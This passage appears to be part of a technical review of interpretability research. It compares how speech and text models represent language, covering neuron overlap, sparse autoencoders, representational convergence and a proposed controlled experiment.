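Matching languages accounted for 56.6% of the overlap between speech and text neurons when the decoder produced its first token, 34.6% at the sixth and 36.8% at the eleventh. An even spread over five languages would give 20%. Nakai and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift toward modality-specific processing, but they also report that the total overlap grew. If it grew by more than about 63% by the sixth token, the number of neurons shared by matching languages also rose. The share measures how language-specific the shared neurons are, so it can fall while speech and text share more neurons overall.

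They also tested whether neurons that control the output language in speech transcription do the same when the model repeats written text. They found these neurons while the model transcribed speech, then replaced their activations with values typical of another language. When they used neurons from the eleventh step to push German transcription toward Chinese, 86% of the output tokens were in Chinese or Japanese script, compared with 32% when the model was repeating written German. Across language pairs, the effect on text averaged 0.49 times the effect on speech. The effect on text may be weaker because a model that only has to copy visible text is harder to redirect. Measuring the effect of neurons found during text repetition would provide a useful comparison.

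The broadest neuron-level test covers emotion, gender, spoken language and animal sounds in three audio-language models. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, averaged each neuron's activation over, for example, angry recordings and subtracted its average over the other emotions:

$$s(c) = \mu(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mu(c').$$

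They did the same with written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry" and kept the neurons near the top of both lists. Cosine similarity between whole activations showed almost no match between "angry" in sound and in text. For emotion, gender and language, whether the labels matched explained under 2% of the variation in cosine similarity, but 9 to 92% of the variation in overlap between neuron lists, depending on the model and task.

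These neurons also affect the models' answers. In 42 of 72 cases, moving them in a direction computed only from text pushed the model toward the intended answer to an audio question more than moving random neurons did. Setting them to zero damaged the relevant task before unrelated ones in 10 of 12 cases. In Qwen2.5-Omni, zeroing about 1,600 neurons damaged the emotion task, while the other tasks were not damaged until about 72,000 were zeroed. The effects were weakest in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a transcript from Whisper.

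This is good evidence that one neuron can do the same job for both modalities. But all three models were text models that developers later trained to accept audio, so reusing the text neurons was an easy solution. A model like HuBERT has no text neurons to reuse. Experiments on a shared network can show whether it treats two inputs alike, but not whether training on speech alone would produce the same features.

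### The same sentences, written and spoken

Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Waves*, compared separate speech and text models, along with two models trained on both. They used audiobook recordings and a spoken version of SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative, which they made with a speech synthesiser. For speech, they averaged the frames of each word. They then grouped the word vectors in each layer into 600 clusters and checked whether the clusters matched categories such as parts of speech. A cluster matched if at least 90% of its words belonged to one category, so a cluster of 20 words needed 18 nouns to count as a noun cluster. The score averages two percentages:

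$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{matching clusters}}{\text{all clusters}} + \frac{\text{categories found}}{\text{all categories}}\right)\times 100.$$

BERT's clusters matched some linguistic categories starting in the first layers. In HuBERT, matching clusters were less common throughout, first appearing in the middle layers and peaking in the upper ones. Some HuBERT clusters instead grouped words by sound, for example names that begin like "John". Ersoy and colleagues suggest that speech models have less capacity left for linguistic categories because they must also represent voices and intonation.

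The early difference follows almost directly from the input. BERT receives word pieces, so identical words start out with identical vectors, whereas HuBERT has to identify words from audio. A text model that received single letters would also have to combine them into words first. The lower overall score is harder to interpret, because HuBERT-base was trained on far fewer words. Its 960 hours of audiobooks contain roughly nine million words at normal reading speed, while BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion. Clustering also reflects whatever varies most in an activation, so a few dimensions could represent parts of speech well without producing noun clusters.

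After further training on sentiment, HuBERT identified 93.3% of positive sentences and BERT 95.0%. For negative sentences, the figures were 87.5% and 93.2%. Ersoy and colleagues attribute this gap partly to intonation, which often conveys sentiment in speech. But they synthesised the speech from text alone, so the intonation can't contain much information that the words don't. HuBERT may just be worse at recognising words like "not" or at combining them with what follows.

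Using the same analysis for speech and text models removes differences in evaluation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts activations in speech models such as WavLM and text models such as BERT from a set of known features, then leaves out one feature at a time to measure how much worse the prediction gets. Any difference in the results then comes from the models, but it could be due to their architecture, data or objective rather than modality.

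### The same objective in separate models

*data2vec* (2022) comes closer to isolating modality because it trains separate models on speech, images and text with the same learning objective. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes the full input, while another, the student, receives a partly masked version and learns to predict the activations in the teacher's top layers. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the input encoding, the normalisation of activations and the choice of which parts to mask still depend on the modality.

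Interpretability work on data2vec seems to have studied each modality only separately. Pasad found that phone information peaks twice across the layers of the speech model, whichever variant of CCA was used. The obvious next step is to run the same analysis on all three data2vec models to see, for example, whether word information also peaks twice in the text model.

The next step is to run the same analysis on all three models and check, for example, whether the text model also has two peaks for word information.

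Even with an identical loss, the speech and text models learn to predict different things, because the student predicts the teacher's activations, which depend on the teacher's input. Huo and Dunbar's results suggest that this difference could matter more than the form of the loss.

### Dictionaries shared between models

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives each model its own encoder and decoder but has them all use the same list of features. An encoder for model $i$ turns its activations into a sparse code $Z$, and the decoder $D^{(j)}$ for any model $j$ tries to reconstruct that model's activations for the same inputs:

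$$\widehat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}.$$

If feature 12 of a jointly trained SAE responds to [b] in HuBERT, training encourages it to respond to [b] in Whisper as well. The two models' frames cover the same stretches of time, so joint training would be a natural way to find shared features that separately trained SAEs miss. Using it on a speech model and a text model would first require matching frames with words.

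*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such methods align features only by their position in the list, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. The methods may also find too much agreement, because a decoder can learn that BERT has a certain activation whenever HuBERT processes the word "bad", even if the two networks represent the word in unrelated ways. A feature should count as shared only if it is active when either model's own encoder produces the code and changing it has similar effects in both models.

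With a shared dictionary, one can also ask which modality each feature belongs to. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, did this for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For feature $k$ and $m$ image–caption pairs, their score is

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{z^{\text{image}}_{ik}}{z^{\text{image}}_{ik} + z^{\text{text}}_{ik}}.$$

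A score near 1 means that images activate the feature much more than captions do. Yan and colleagues call a feature cross-modal if its score lies within one standard deviation of the average, and find that most features are. But this rule would label about two thirds of features cross-modal for any bell-shaped distribution of scores. CLIP's scores also lean toward text, so a feature near the average isn't necessarily balanced. Fixed cut-offs, like those used for CosyVoice3, avoid this problem.

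Removing features gave modest support for the categories. Removing the image features lowered the probability of the original gender label for a picture from 0.834 to 0.785, while removing random features lowered it to 0.815.

### Do all models converge on one representation?

Modality would matter much less if models trained on different modalities ended up with the same representation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge, even across modalities, on a shared model of the world that produced the data.

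Their main evidence came from nearest neighbours. Take $n$ images with captions, and find the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in a vision model and the $k$ captions closest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that agree:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}.$$

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated this test with more data. With 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, the score was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs to choose neighbours from, it fell to 0.008. Two models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the score for images and text stayed stable. Image and text models both place cars near other cars, for example, but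 differ in which cars they place closest together.

Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for audio and text, using 100,000 captioned sounds. More capable language models didn't match the audio model better, possibly because the captions were so short. They tested general audio, so the result doesn't settle what happens with speech and transcripts. Comparing speech with transcripts would also be a strange test of the hypothesis, because a recording and its transcript contain the same words, and two models could agree by recognising those words without sharing any model of the world.

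*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) found that a speech encoder trained with images was more similar to text encoders than wav2vec 2.0 was. But the training had mainly made the encoder's representations of recordings of the same word more alike, while its representations of synonyms became slightly less similar in the later layers.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about when models converge. It proves that separately trained models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another will learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their modalities depict the same world and their training pairs connect the same states of that world. The theorem doesn't predict that HuBERT and BERT converge, because they don't train on such pairs and a transcript omits the speaker's voice. The training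 objective also had a large effect in the paper's experiments, where a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better than next-token models 660 times its size.

Comparing full activations may miss some agreement between modalities. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that SAE features often align better across modalities than the activations they come from. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a few neurons can match when whole activations don't.

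### Why similar geometry isn't enough

Suppose one speech model has a neuron $v$ that is 1 for voiced sounds and a neuron $l$ that is 1 when the lips are closed. A second model has the same activations, rotated by 45 degrees:

$$n_1 = \frac{v + l}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{v - l}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

All distances between sounds are the same in both models, so each sound has the same nearest neighbours. A linear probe for voicing also works equally well in both. But $n_1$ is 1.41 for [b], 0.71 for both [d] and [p], and 0 for [t]. Someone who listens to the clips that activate it most would call it a [b] neuron, although neither model has a separate feature for [b]. A rotation can therefore change the labels people give individual neurons without changing the conclusions they draw from probes.

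Similarity scores can also miss small but important features. A common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs and gives most weight to the directions with the most variation. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, three directions accounted for 80% of that weight. A model could stop distinguishing [b] from [p] and its CKA score would hardly change.

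Similar geometry also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Although speech and text representations align in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, Hsu and colleagues found that the model answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning problems correctly from text but only 59.9% from speech. On one task, following a chain of statements about who is lying, accuracy was 89.6% from text and 52.0% from speech. An explanation of how the model solves these problems from text may therefore not apply when they are spoken.

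### Which differences come from speech itself?

The wider spread of attention in Qwen2.5-Omni is the best candidate for an effect of the input, because the same layers process spoken and written questions. But speech may have this effect mainly because it takes so many tokens. When Hsu and colleagues sped up the recordings by a factor of 1.2, the model correctly answered 61 of the 178 questions that it had gotten wrong only when they were spoken. Making the written questions longer by repeating each word lowered accuracy. Long sequences could also explain much of the weak, diffuse factual recall in SpiritLM.

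The input also partly explains where language identity appears in SeamlessM4T v2. Nakai and colleagues found that language-specific neurons peak in the first layer of the text encoder, but in roughly layers 4 to 10 of the speech encoder. A single frame of Chinese speech often isn't enough to identify the language, while Chinese characters reveal it immediately. The two encoders also have different architectures, which may affect the exact layers.

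Most of the other differences can't yet be attributed to modality. Training labels can change the order of layers within speech models, and the low label scores for speech features in CosyVoice3 may reflect the labelling model. The large number of features needed to erase an accent depends on the classifier. Hsu and colleagues say that finding the cause of the gap between speech and text accuracy would require models trained on matched mixtures of data.

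A more decisive experiment would turn text into speech one step at a time. It would train the same transformer on the same audiobooks in five forms:

| Input | Length of "bad tip" | What changes from the previous form |
|---|---|---|
| Written words | 2 tokens | |
| Phone symbols | 6 tokens | Words become sequences of sounds |
| Phone symbols repeated for every frame | 30 tokens | Length and timing |
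| Discrete tokens from real recordings | 30 tokens | Variation between speakers and recordings |
| Continuous frames | 30 vectors | No fixed vocabulary |

For all five versions of the input, models would learn to predict the same masked words, so the masking and target stay constant. A second set of models would predict the next word instead, to measure the effect of the objective. Researchers would apply the same probes, SAEs and interventions to every model, using the same phone and word labels. If SAE features became harder to identify in the third version, the cause would be length; if only in the fourth, it would be acoustic variation. If results differed more between the two objectives than among the five versions, training would be the better explanation.

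An experiment on this question could reuse much of the design of *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026). That paper trains speech models with three objectives, using two random seeds for each, and adds a baseline trained on sounds other than speech. Each model took between 16 and 100 hours to train. With similar training times, an experiment with five inputs, two objectives and three seeds would need 30 models and roughly 500 to 3,000 hours.

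Nine million words would be enough to study phones and common words, but probably not factual recall. Adding images would be harder. One could render each sentence as a picture, which keeps the words and removes the fixed vocabulary, but a network that processes pictures of text may have little in common with one that recognises objects in photographs.
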